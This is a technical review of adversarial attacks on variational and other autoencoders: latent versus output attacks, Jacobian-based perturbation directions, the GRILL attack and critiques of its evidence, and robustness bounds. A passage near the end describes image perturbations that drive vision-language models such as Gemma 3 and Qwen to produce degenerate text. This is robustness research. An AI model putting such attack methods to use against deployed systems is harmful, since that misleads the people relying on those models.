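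To score an attack, researchers passed each reconstruction back through the encoder and classified the resulting latent. This second pass raised the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60 per cent on average, so a large share of its errors without it were on latents that did not decode to the digit it predicted.

The target digit 4 is an extreme case. On MNIST, the classifier attack made the classifier label every attacked image a 4, but after the second pass the success rate was zero for all nine source digits, and most of the reconstructions looked like a 5. The latent attack, which aimed at the average latent of the 4s, succeeded for 54 to 100 per cent of images, depending on the source digit. With 0 as the target, the success rate averaged over source digits was about 75 per cent for the classifier attack and 99 per cent for the latent attack.

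The choice of target image mattered as much. On SVHN, Kos and colleagues aimed the latent attack at one random image of each digit. The attack succeeded 90 to 99 per cent of the time when the target was the image of a 5, but only 5 to 14 per cent of the time when it was the image of an 8, so a single success rate for this model would have meant little.

For the target 0 on SVHN, the classifier-based score averages 61 per cent for the latent attack and 2 per cent for the output attack. Kos and colleagues, judging by eye, counted about 85 and 5 convincing zeros in 100, so the automatic score was stricter. Both attacks gave distortion the same weight, but their losses have different scales, and the average perturbation norm was 2.80 for the latent attack and 2.36 for the output attack. That difference looks too small to explain the gap in success.

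Their evidence that the two attacks are equally good on MNIST is weaker than it seems. The success rates they report for a latent attack and an output attack match to the second decimal for all 90 pairs of digits. They say this is expected because the target is the same, but two different losses are unlikely to agree so exactly, and a duplicated table is a more likely explanation. Other tables for the output attack also show high success rates on MNIST. On CelebA, they scaled the faces to 64 by 64 pixels and judged the results by eye. There the output attack did better than the latent attack with a smaller perturbation (a norm of 8.98 against 9.78).

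The choice of optimiser also affected how well attacks worked. Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted output attack with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Out of 100 digits, the attack changed the class of none in the VAE's reconstructions and two in the VAE-GAN's.

### The same models under two attacks

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared latent and output attacks on a larger scale. They tested a VAE with fully connected layers, a convolutional VAE and four versions of DRAW. The DRAW models built each image in 1 or 16 steps, with or without an attention mechanism that restricts each step to a small window of the image. They tested all six models on three datasets, with two latent sizes and both attacks, for a total of 72 treatments. For each dataset they drew 20 pairs of original and target images, and in every treatment they attacked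 each pair with 51 values of C, for a total of 73,440 settings. Because a VAE draws its latent at random, they averaged over 128 attacks for each setting.

The table gives the average AUDDC over the three datasets, where a higher score means that the attack achieved less for its distortion.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
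| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| DRAW, 1 step | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals are at most ±0.03. The latent attack did somewhat better than the output attack against the first four models, but far worse against both 16-step models. 16-step DRAW without attention is the second most robust model in the table when judged by latent attacks alone, but the least robust when judged by output attacks. On SVHN, 16-step DRAW with attention scored 0.96 under one attack and 0.34 under the other.

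A score of 0.95 was a warning sign even without the second attack, because fading the original into the target scores about 0.5 against an accurate autoencoder.

Tabacof and colleagues suggested in 2016 that DRAW might resist attack because it uses feedback from its reconstruction error. This feedback may instead hinder the search for a latent attack. In the 16-step model, the encoder's output at each step depends on what the decoder has already drawn, so a latent attack has to match 16 linked sets of numbers, and an early mismatch disrupts the later sets. An output attack only has to match the target in the final image, whatever the earlier steps produce. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this explanation.

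They concluded that both recurrence (drawing in several steps) and attention make DRAW more resistant. Their summary scores, which average the two attacks, are 0.51 and 0.71 for the 16-step models without and with attention. But an attacker would use whichever attack works better, so the relevant score for each model is the lower of the two. By that measure, recurrence without attention offers no more protection than a simple VAE. Attention still helps, raising the lower score from 0.19 to 0.33 with 1 step and from 0.26 to 0.47 with 16. A third attack that works better than both could reduce these scores further.

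Which dataset was hardest to attack also depended on the type of attack. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe CelebA as the hardest, but this holds only for latent attacks, where it scored 0.49 against 0.47 for MNIST and the confidence intervals overlapped. Under output attacks, MNIST was clearly harder, at 0.46 against 0.31 for CelebA.

### Why the output attack of 2016 produced only blur

Tabacof and colleagues only managed to blur the reconstruction with an output attack, even though output attacks can defeat models that latent attacks cannot. Their choice of models partly explains this. They attacked fully connected and convolutional VAEs, and in the 2018 results the latent attack also did better on these two types, on average. The output attack did better only on 16-step DRAW, which Tabacof and colleagues had not tried.

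A good AUDDC also doesn't guarantee that the output looks like the target. An output halfway between the original and the target has covered half the L2 distance, so a blurry image can score well. When Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues inspected the images, they found no attack that reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

The form of the loss may also have contributed. On MNIST, the VAEs of 2016 and 2018 modelled each pixel as black or white with some probability, and decoders usually compute this probability with a sigmoid. If a pixel's output is 0.01 and its target is 1, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the sigmoid's input has a magnitude of about 0.02, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. At an output of 0.5, the magnitude is 0.25. An L2 attack therefore mainly changes pixels that are already grey, such as those at the edges of strokes, which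 blurs the digit. For the pixel with output 0.01, the cross-entropy loss, which Kos and colleagues used for reconstructions, has a derivative of magnitude 0.99, about fifty times that of the squared error.

The 2018 results partly fit this account. On MNIST, the output attack, which used L2, was weaker than the latent attack on both the VAE (0.35 against 0.27) and the convolutional VAE (0.56 against 0.35). On SVHN and CelebA, where the models treated pixels as normally distributed, the gap vanished or reversed. But the account does not explain why the output attack by Kos and colleagues failed on SVHN. Kos and colleagues pointed out that Tabacof and colleagues gave no settings for their own failed attempt, so the cause remains uncertain.

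### Directions that the encoder and decoder stretch together

When the allowed perturbation is very small, an attacker can choose it without a long search by moving the image along the leading eigenvector of J_EᵀJ_DᵀJ_DJ_E, where J_E and J_D are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. This is the input direction that the encoder and decoder together stretch most. Power iteration finds this direction without computing any full matrix.

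The two main studies of this approach mostly use the encoder alone. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) approximate the shift that a perturbation δ causes in the encoder's mean as Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of that mean at the clean image. They compute J only once per image and maximise ‖Jδ‖² over perturbations with a norm of at most 1. They trained six perturbations for each image because different starting points gave different results. Unless the two largest singular values of J are equal, only two perturbations reach the maximum, and they differ only in sign, so the different results suggest that the search had not always finished.

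Kuzina and colleagues also ran targeted latent attacks with symmetric KL on FashionMNIST VAEs trained with β from 0.5 to 10. As β rose, the distance between the attacked and clean latents fell, which would normally count as greater robustness. But the attacked reconstructions remained closer to the target than to the original, and the perturbations did not become more visible.

Kuzina and colleagues' attack on NVAE, trained on CelebA faces, shows the same separation between latent and output. They matched the target only in NVAE's top latent groups, which hold the global structure. They measured similarity with a multi-scale version of SSIM, on which identical images score 1.

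| Top groups attacked | Latent distance | Attacked and clean reconstruction | Attacked and target reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The experiment covered 45 attacks, on 15 faces with 3 targets each. With eight groups, the latent distance was about three times as large as with one, but the reconstruction changed less. Part of the increase in distance may come from adding up more groups. The attacked inputs still looked like the original faces, with similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, while their reconstructions took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile.

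Khan and Storkey used the leading eigenvalue as a robustness score. They trained 50 β-VAEs on each of MNIST and FashionMNIST, with β spaced logarithmically from 0.01 to 10, and found that the eigenvalue fell as β rose. They then perturbed the test images along the five leading eigenvectors and measured the squared error between the original image and the attacked reconstruction. All five directions caused large errors when β was small, and causing the same error at a larger β required a larger step.

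The printed formula for their attack multiplies the step by the eigenvalue, which complicates this comparison. If their experiments followed the formula, a model with a smaller eigenvalue received a smaller perturbation at the same nominal step, and that alone would have made it look more robust.

Khan and Storkey also report that a larger β makes the encoder respond more evenly in all directions. They infer this from a fall in −Σ λₖ log λₖ, where the λₖ are the eigenvalues. But this score also depends on the overall size of the eigenvalues, so shrinking them all can lower it without making the response more even. For example, two equal eigenvalues give a score of 0.46 if both are 0.1 and 0.09 if both are 0.01, though the response is perfectly even in both cases.

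A supplementary analysis includes the decoder's Jacobian, which gives the joint direction described above. The leading eigenvalue was higher than for the encoder alone, and it again fell as β rose. This result is more relevant to output damage than the encoder-only result, because rescaling the latent changes the encoder's eigenvalues but not the joint ones.

The two studies' results are compatible. Raising β can reduce the stretching near an image but still leave enough for an attack with a norm of 1 to succeed, especially if the attack takes many steps and doesn't rely only on the Jacobian at the starting point.

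### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks above are sample-specific, because they compute a new δ for every image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that maximises the average damage over a set of images:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ Δ(Y(xᵢ + δ), Y(xᵢ)) with ‖δ‖ ≤ c.

To build a universal perturbation δ, the attacker optimises one pattern on a sample of images and can then add it to new inputs without seeing them in advance. It usually does less damage to each image than a perturbation made for that image. For small budgets and squared L2 damage, the best universal δ is the leading eigenvector of the average of JᵢᵀJᵢ, where Jᵢ is the autoencoder's Jacobian at image i. Suppose the autoencoder stretches one direction by 3 at one image and a perpendicular direction by 3 at another, and does not respond to any other direction at either image. Separate perturbations of L2 norm c cause L2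 damage of 3c on each image, while a single perturbation of the same norm, split evenly between the two directions, causes about 2.1c on each. If the images shared their worst direction, a universal perturbation would do as much damage as separate ones.

A perfectly optimised sample-specific attack always does at least as much damage to an image as a universal one with the same budget. If the universal attack does more damage in an experiment, the sample-specific search stopped too early. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues test both kinds.

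## Ill-conditioned layers and attacks that stop too early

Some layers of an autoencoder have singular values close to zero, so gradients shrink in certain directions as they pass back through those layers. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that standard attacks therefore settle on weak perturbations, which makes the autoencoder look more robust than it is. Their attack also rewards changes in the intermediate layers. It did more damage than standard attacks on several models, but it is much less certain that the improvement comes from repairing weak gradients.

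The attack first appeared in May 2025 as ALMA (Aggregated Lipschitz Maximization Attack) and was later renamed GRILL (Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers). A simpler version, which uses only the latent and the output, was renamed from LMA to LGR (Latent Gradient Restoration).

### Multiplying latent change by output damage

Write A for the change in the latent, Δ(E(x + δ), E(x)), and B for the output damage, Δ(Y(x + δ), Y(x)). An untargeted latent attack maximises A, and a maximum-damage output attack maximises B. LGR maximises A · B within the same perturbation budget. By the product rule, its gradient with respect to δ is

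∇(A · B) = A∇B + B∇A.

Computing ∇B requires backpropagating through the decoder and then the encoder, so small singular values in the decoder can shrink this gradient. Computing ∇A involves only the encoder, so the attack can still follow ∇A when the decoder makes ∇B too small to be useful.

Dividing by A · B gives

∇(A · B)/(A · B) = ∇A/A + ∇B/B,

and the right-hand side is the gradient of log A + log B. LGR therefore moves in the same direction as an attack on the sum of the logarithms, where only relative changes count. If someone multiplies the latent by 100 and adjusts the decoder to match, A and ∇A both grow a hundredfold and the direction stays the same. An attack on the plain sum A + B would turn into something close to a pure latent attack.

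The product restores less of the gradient than Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest when they write that the gradient stays non-negligible unless both terms vanish. B multiplies ∇A, so a decoder that pushes B towards zero also shrinks the encoder's contribution. If the output does not change at all near the clean image, B and ∇B are both zero, so the whole gradient is zero however far the latent moves.

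The two terms can also favour different perturbations, which weakens the attack. One example is the encoder (3x₁, x₂) and decoder (z₁/3, 5z₂) from the comparison of attack objectives, with an L2 budget of 0.1. The latent term favours changing x₁, and the output term favours changing x₂. Their product is largest at about δ = (0.068, 0.074), where the output damage is 0.37. The output attack changes only x₂ and reaches 0.5.

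When both searches find their true maximum, LGR cannot damage the output more than an output attack that uses the same distance. LGR can do more damage only if the output attack gets stuck or runs out of steps.

### Summing over every layer

LGR doesn't help when the blockage lies inside the encoder, because ∇A must then pass through the blockage too. GRILL deals with this by cutting the network at every layer. In an autoencoder with layers f₁, …, fₙ, a cut after layer k makes the first k layers the "encoder" and the rest the "decoder". In GRILL's notation, δₖ is the distance between the clean and attacked activations after layer k, and δ* is the output damage, so both are distances, not perturbations.

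For the cut after layer k, the LGR objective is δₖ · δ*. The output is the same wherever the cut falls, so δ* comes out of the sum over all cuts:

Σ δₖ · δ* = δ* · Σ δₖ,  for k = 1, …, n − 1.

The gradient of this objective is

(Σ δₖ)∇δ* + δ* · Σ ∇δₖ.

Each ∇δₖ passes back through only the first k layers. The term for layer 1 passes through only that layer, so a later layer that blocks gradients cannot affect its direction. The factor δ* still scales these terms.

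The sum adds layer distances that have no common scale. If the activations change by 200 in one layer and by 1 in another, a 1 per cent increase in the larger change raises the sum as much as tripling the smaller one. Layers with many units or large activations can therefore dominate the sum under the L2 distance, whereas the cosine distance always lies between 0 and 2. The 2025 version weighted the layers according to their condition numbers, but the 2026 version adds the distances unweighted.

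### Universal attacks on five autoencoders

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues trained a β-VAE and a TC-VAE on CelebA faces. They also used published weights for NVAE (trained on CelebA), a diffusion autoencoder (trained on FFHQ, another face dataset) and a masked autoencoder (trained on ImageNet photographs). They combined each attack with each of three distances (L2, Wasserstein and cosine). For each combination and budget, they optimised one universal perturbation with Adam and measured the damage to the output, in L2 distance, on 2,000 images.

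The table compares the best version of their attack with the strongest baseline. The 2025 columns give mean damage.

| Model | Baseline, 2025 | New attack, 2025 | Gain, 2025 | Gain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 9.08 | 12.75 | 40% | About nil |
| TC-VAE | 9.61 | 11.61 | 21% | Up to 12.66% |
| NVAE | 35.64 | 60.10 | 69% | 38.11–56.66% |
| Diffusion autoencoder | 89.04 | 99.94 | 12% | 13.89–16.31% |
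| Masked autoencoder | – | – | – | About nil |

The 2025 percentages follow from the two means beside them. For the TC-VAE, the 2025 text reports a gain of 22.98 per cent, slightly more than its means imply. In the 2026 results for the masked autoencoder, GRILL did not beat the baselines on average, although it distorted some images more than they did.

Both the baselines and the weights changed between the versions, so a difference between the two gain columns can't be attributed to either change alone. These differences can be large. The β-VAE's gain fell from 40 per cent to about zero, a bigger change than the entire gain on the diffusion autoencoder.

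The two thousand images also give less statistical support than their number suggests, because they all receive the same perturbation. The results show how the damage varies from image to image, but not how it varies between runs of the search. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues learned only one perturbation per setting, with a single run of each search, and another random start could give a different result. The NVAE gain is large and appears at every budget tested, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A gain of a few per cent on one model would need repeated runs.

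The budgets also differ widely, letting each pixel change by 0.035 to 0.05 for NVAE and by 0.21 to 0.30 for the diffusion autoencoder. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose these ranges by a search that balanced visibility against attack strength. A change of 0.30 could be visible whether pixel values run from 0 to 1, where it is 30 per cent of the range from black to white, or from −1 to 1, where it is 15 per cent.

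For attacks on one image at a time, the paper shows only examples, with smaller budgets of 0.03 for NVAE and 0.08 for the diffusion autoencoder. In these examples, the baseline attacks barely change the reconstruction, while GRILL visibly distorts it.

### A large condition number is not amplification

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues write that compression produces ill-conditioned mappings "that can amplify small input perturbations". An ill-conditioned layer can do this, but its condition number does not show whether it does. Consider the matrices

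M₁ = diag(1, 0.000001)

M₂ = diag(100, 100).

The largest singular value of a matrix determines how much it can amplify a perturbation. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so a tiny smallest value can make it enormous without amplifying any perturbation more. M₁ has a condition number of a million but never amplifies a perturbation, because its Lipschitz constant is 1. M₂ amplifies every perturbation a hundredfold, even though its condition number is 1, the best possible.

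An excellent autoencoder can have an infinite condition number. The projection that perfectly reconstructs data on a flat surface never amplifies a perturbation, but it erases every perturbation perpendicular to the surface, so some of its singular values are zero. Under the GRILL paper's definition, any encoder with fewer latent dimensions than pixels has an infinite condition number, because it must erase perturbations in some input directions. The paper calls this structural ill-conditioning and distinguishes it from learned ill-conditioning, which arises in training.

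A network can be both ill-conditioned and vulnerable when a layer's condition number is high because its largest singular value is large. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) illustrates this with a network trained under a penalty on the sum of its singular values, which left a few directions dominant. The layer multiplied a small adversarial perturbation by roughly its largest singular value, with no contribution from the small singular values, and the perturbation came to dominate the layer's output.

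Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also suggest that small singular values in the encoder can mask large ones in the decoder. Suppose the encoder is M₁ and the decoder is diag(1, 1000). The decoder multiplies changes in z₂ by 1000, but a perturbation of 0.1 in x₂ moves z₂ by only 0.0000001 and the output by 0.0001. An attacker who can change only the input can use this direction only if the encoder responds more strongly at some other input within the perturbation budget, and they accept that such directions are "not immediately exploitable".

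### Small gradients where little damage is possible

The argument about gradients needs a closer look at how they pass through a layer. Let J be the layer's Jacobian, and let it map the unit input direction vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is a unit output direction and σᵢ a singular value. If g is the gradient of the damage with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to its input is Jᵀg. Its component along vᵢ is

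σᵢ · ⟨uᵢ, g⟩.

A near-zero σᵢ therefore weakens the gradient only along vᵢ. Moving the layer's input by a small amount a along vᵢ changes its output by σᵢ · a, so to first order this movement does almost no damage anyway. With M₁ and g = (1, 1), the gradient becomes (1, 0.000001). The attacker correctly moves along the first coordinate and loses almost nothing by ignoring the second.

Small singular values are a serious obstacle in training, as Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues note, citing a 2017 study by Pennington and others. But an attacker needs only one harmful direction, while training may have to make progress in every direction to fit a target, including those in which the gradient is tiny. In the two-pixel example near the start, with singular values of 3 and 0.1, gradient ascent quickly favoured the direction with the larger value, and it would have done so faster if the second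 value had been smaller.

For small perturbations under an L2 budget, the speed of the search depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. With values of 3, 2.9 and 0.1, the condition number is still 30, but the search takes much longer to separate the first two directions. Stopping before they separate weakens the attack only slightly, because every mixture of those two directions is stretched by a factor of at least 2.9.

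Many layers together can weaken the gradient in all directions. Take two layers whose matrices are

diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1).

Two linear layers with weight matrices diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1) each have a condition number of 100. Their product is diag(0.01, 0.01), which shrinks every perturbation and every gradient by a factor of 100. Ten such pairs in sequence shrink them by a factor of 10²⁰. The complete network still has a condition number of 1, so the condition numbers of single layers can be a poor guide to the whole network.

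However, this network really is insensitive. In a linear network, a tiny gradient means that an attack can do only tiny damage, so one that stops early would have achieved little more by continuing. An accurate autoencoder cannot shrink every difference this way. If two images are far apart compared with their reconstruction errors, their outputs must differ by nearly as much as the images do, so the gradient cannot be close to zero in every direction all along the line between them.

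### How small a gradient has to be to mislead an optimiser

Adam, a common optimiser, divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's recent size, so its steps stay nearly the same if all entries become a thousand times smaller. This stops working when the entries approach the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid division by zero. With that value, an entry that stays near 10⁻¹⁰ produces about 1 per cent of the normal step.

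Rounding in the computer's arithmetic is another way for tiny gradients to go wrong. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studied this problem in classifiers attacked through cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient contains a factor close to zero. Suppose it has two classes and the logit of the correct class is 20 higher than the other. The wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the exact gradient with respect to the logits is

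(−2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹).

32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1, so the first entry can come out as zero and half of the signal is lost. With a difference of 110, the second entry also becomes zero because it is below the smallest positive number the format can represent. The attack then has no gradient and stops, although a small perturbation might still change the label.

Yu and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the logits before computing the loss. They divide the logits by the difference between the two largest and multiply by a constant derived from their theory. This preserves the order of the classes and makes the gradient large enough for the computer to handle. On MNIST and two sets of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks with this loss were stronger than attacks with cross-entropy and three other losses, so the vanishing gradient had made the models look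 more robust than they were.

Their result supports the general concern of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, but the mechanism doesn't directly apply to autoencoders. Cross-entropy has a flat region wherever the classifier is confident, even if its logits respond strongly to the input. The L2 distance between two reconstructions has no such region of its own, so the flatness would have to come from the autoencoder. Repeating the attack in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps much smaller differences, would be an easy test for rounding. If the damage stayed the same, rounding would not be the reason for the weak baseline.

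### A case in which the explanation works

Nonlinear layers can hide a harmful perturbation from an attack. Suppose both pixels of the clean image are 0, the encoder copies them into the latent, and the decoder is

D(z₁, z₂) = (0.1z₁, 10 · ReLU(z₂ − 0.05)).

The attack may change each pixel by up to 0.1 and starts with both at 0.001. The second output stays at zero until x₂ passes 0.05, so an output attack gets no gradient for x₂. It raises x₁ to 0.1 and stops with a damage of 0.01. If it had also raised x₂ to 0.1, the second output would have reached 0.5, about fifty times the damage.

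LGR finds this perturbation. Its latent term rewards any growth in x₂, which soon passes 0.05, and beyond that point the output term rewards growth too. A plain latent attack also succeeds. If the flat stretch were inside the encoder, both the output attack and the latent attack could get stuck, and GRILL's terms for earlier layers could move the search past it.

The product fails if the first output is removed from the example. The damage is then exactly zero at the start, so LGR multiplies the latent change by zero and never moves, while the plain latent attack still works.

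At the clean image, the autoencoder's Jacobian has a singular value of zero along x₂, as the theory of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues requires, but the cause is the inactive ReLU rather than an ill-conditioned weight matrix. Their plots show the approximate singular values of each layer's weights and omit operations whose condition number is not well defined. A layer with well-conditioned weights can still block gradients wherever its units are inactive, and one with ill-conditioned weights may block only harmless directions. Measuring the Jacobian's singular values along the attack's path would test the theory more directly.

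### Evidence for the proposed cause

The 2026 results seem at first to follow the theory. NVAE has several layers with extremely small singular values and shows the largest gain. In the diffusion autoencoder, only the encoder's last layer is severely ill-conditioned, and the gain is moderate. The β-VAE and the masked autoencoder have no such layers and show almost no gain.

However, the two ill-conditioned models, NVAE and the diffusion autoencoder, also faced a weaker set of baseline attacks than the others. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran both latent and output attacks on the β-VAE, the TC-VAE and the masked autoencoder. On NVAE and the diffusion autoencoder they ran only latent attacks and GRILL, and worked on the encoder alone, because decoding takes a lot of computation. Their discussion of the diffusion autoencoder contradicts this set-up by naming an output attack as the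 baseline.

Even a latent attack that reaches its maximum can do little damage to the output. In Kuzina and colleagues' tests on NVAE, the largest latent distance came with the smallest change in the reconstruction. GRILL's gain of 38 to 57 per cent over a latent attack shows that its objective leads to more harmful perturbations of NVAE, but not that the latent attack stopped before reaching its maximum. Comparing the latent distances the two attacks reach could show that it did, because the latent attack must have stopped short if GRILL's perturbation also moved the latent further.

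The best evidence of an attack that stopped too early comes from the TC-VAE, where GRILL did up to 12.66 per cent more L2 damage than an output attack that maximised L2 damage directly. A perfect output attack would do at least as much L2 damage as GRILL on the images it was optimised for, so this one must have missed a better perturbation. But the TC-VAE has no severely ill-conditioned layers, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues conclude that GRILL has benefits "beyond restoring gradients". Its extra terms may instead help the search escape poor local maxima.

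The diffusion autoencoder's last encoder layer nearly erases some directions in the activations. If a perturbation changes the activations only along those directions, almost none of the change reaches the latent vector, so rewarding it cannot make the attack through that vector much more harmful. GRILL's advantage must come from other directions, from a nonlinear effect earlier in the encoder, or from the noise map that also feeds the decoder.

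Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then varied GRILL, attacking NVAE with a budget of 0.05 and the Wasserstein distance. The damage rose steadily as they included more layers, from the 30 per cent nearest the latent up to all of them. When they removed the factor δ* and maximised the sum Σ δₖ, the damage was considerably lower, which they took as evidence that the product restores gradients.

The ablation shows that δ* is useful, but there is a simpler explanation for why. Without δ*, the attack's objective rewards any change in any layer, even one that later layers remove. Multiplying by δ* ties those changes to the end of the network, which was presumably the latent on NVAE, where GRILL worked on the encoder alone. A control that combined δ* with the other distances in a weighted sum would help separate the effect of multiplying by δ* from the effect of including it.

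They also plotted histograms of the gradient's entries during the attack on NVAE. For the strongest latent attack, the entries formed a narrow peak near zero. GRILL's entries spread more widely and had lower kurtosis, a measure of how sharp a distribution's peak is and how long its tails are. The greater width means little, because it depends on the objective's scale, and GRILL's objective is a product that includes a sum over many layers. Multiplying any objective by 1,000 makes its histogram 1,000 times as wide without changing the direction of the search.

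Kurtosis does not depend on scale, so its drop shows that GRILL spreads the gradient more evenly over the entries. This is consistent with a restored signal, but one would also expect it from adding the gradients of many different objectives. An evenly spread gradient also does not necessarily point towards greater damage.

The most informative missing experiment is an output attack on NVAE, although it would take a lot of compute. Another useful test would start the output attack from GRILL's perturbation. If the damage then stayed high or increased, the output attack's earlier failure would have come from a poor starting region. More random starts and more steps could show whether the output attack can reach a better region without starting from GRILL's perturbation. Until someone runs such tests, the case for GRILL as a stronger attack is good on NVAE, moderate on the TC-VAE and the diffusion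 autoencoder, and absent on the other two. The evidence that near-zero singular values cause the difference is circumstantial.

### Vision–language models

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also tried GRILL on Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two models that give text answers to questions about images. They treated the output logits as the reconstruction and the hidden states as the layers in between. With changes of at most 0.02 per pixel, the strongest baseline mostly led the models to paraphrase their descriptions, while GRILL made them produce degenerate or nonsensical text. Both models have layers with very small singular values, but testing two models is not enough to show that such layers were responsible. The researchers describe these results as initial and qualitative.

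*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, treats small singular values as a way to destroy information instead of an obstacle to the attacker. Its attack changes the model's internal activations and also steers them towards the directions that the next layer shrinks most. The group measures this steering by rescaling each activation vector to length 1 and computing the share of its squared length that lies in those directions. For a layer M₁ = diag(1, 0.000001) and the vector (0.6, 0.8), that share is 0.8² = 0.64.

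They tested the attack on Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, with 100 ImageNet photographs per setting and changes of 0.002 to 0.005 per pixel. They scored each attack by how far the model's answer moved from its answer to the clean photograph. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the new attack beat the strongest of six baselines by 7.90 to 19.74 per cent on Qwen, by up to 7.46 per cent on LLaVA and by up to 0.80 per cent on Gemma. Qwen also had the largest proportion of near-zero singular directions and Gemma the smallest. This ordering fits their explanation, but it covers only three models. They used attack strength on a validation set to choose which layers to steer, which may account for part of the advantage.

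This mechanism avoids one objection to the gradient-based account, because erasing information can be harmful even if no layer amplifies anything. Suppose an attack turns the vector (1, 0) into (0, 1) before it reaches M₁. The layer's output falls from (1, 0) to almost nothing. The damage comes from losing the first component, which M₁ passes on at full strength, so removing that component alone would do the same damage. Steering towards the weak direction is most useful when a preceding layer keeps the vector's length fixed, as normalisation layers in transformers roughly do, since one component can then shrink only if another grows.

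No independent group appears to have published a replication of the GRILL experiments on autoencoders. The follow-up study is not one, since three of its four authors also worked on GRILL, it attacks no autoencoders, and GRILL is not among its six baselines.

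## Guarantees from constrained encoders and decoders

Even a strong attack can only give an upper bound on the (r, ε)-robustness margin, the perturbation size below which the output is likely to stay within r. A lower bound requires a mathematical argument about the model, and researchers have developed such arguments for VAEs.

### A margin computed after training

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, by Camuto and colleagues, gives a formula for the margin of a trained VAE with ε = 0.5. At an input x, the margin is at least approximately

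σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J_μ‖_F.

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation that the encoder outputs for x, and p is the probability that, without an attack, a random latent decodes to within r of the picture decoded from the mean μ. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.98) = 2.05. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian of μ, which is never less than the Jacobian's largest singular value.

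The proof assumes only that the decoder divides latents into good ones, which decode to within r of the reference picture, and bad ones. Suppose σ is 0.1 in every coordinate and p is 0.98. When an attacker shifts μ, the distribution of latents moves with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the shift does the most harm if the bad latents are all those beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Since 2 per cent of the clean draws are bad, this boundary lies 2.05 standard deviations, or 0.205, from μ. The attacker must shift μ by that distance to make half of the draws bad. If the Jacobian's norm is 0.5, this takes a perturbation of norm about 0.41.

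The last step uses the Jacobian at x alone, so the formula is not a certificate. Suppose an encoder with one input has a slope of 0.01 at x but a slope of 10 once the input has risen by 0.05. The formula gives a margin of 20.5, but a perturbation of about 0.07 shifts μ by 0.205. For ReLU networks, the formula has no approximation error as long as the perturbation stays in the region around x where the network is linear, but it doesn't account for the size of that region.

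The derivation also assumes that an attack leaves σ unchanged, which tests by Camuto and colleagues support but do not prove. A VAE with a fixed σ for all inputs satisfies this assumption exactly. Camuto and colleagues also estimated margins for five networks and 25 inputs, using attacks on both μ and σ, and these margins rose almost linearly with the formula's value. The formula is therefore useful for comparing trained models, even without a guarantee.

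Sampling noise also limits how small r can be. Camuto and colleagues state that, to first order, r must exceed √2 times the root-mean-square size of the noise in the output. They call this condition necessary, but their proof uses Markov's inequality, which shows only that it is sufficient. For a single output value whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, the condition requires r to exceed 1.41, yet r = 1 covers 68 per cent of draws.

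### Bounding the change between two noisy reconstructions

Barrett and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds without approximation and that a designer can set before training. Their first theorem assumes that the encoder outputs a normal distribution with independent coordinates. It also assumes known Lipschitz constants L_D for the decoder, L_μ for the encoder's mean μ and L_σ for its standard deviation σ. The attack may change both μ and σ.

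The theorem bounds the probability that the VAE's outputs for the clean image and the attacked image differ by more than r. Each pass through the VAE uses its own random draw.

Let z be the clean latent and z′ the attacked one. The outputs can differ by more than r only if z and z′ are more than r/L_D apart. The average of their squared distance is the squared shift in μ plus all the variances of both draws, and the Lipschitz constants limit this total to

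L_μ²‖δ‖² + (L_σ‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)².

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds a value k with probability at most m/k. Applying it to the squared distance gives

P(change > r) ≤ (L_D/r)² · [L_μ²‖δ‖² + (L_σ‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)²].

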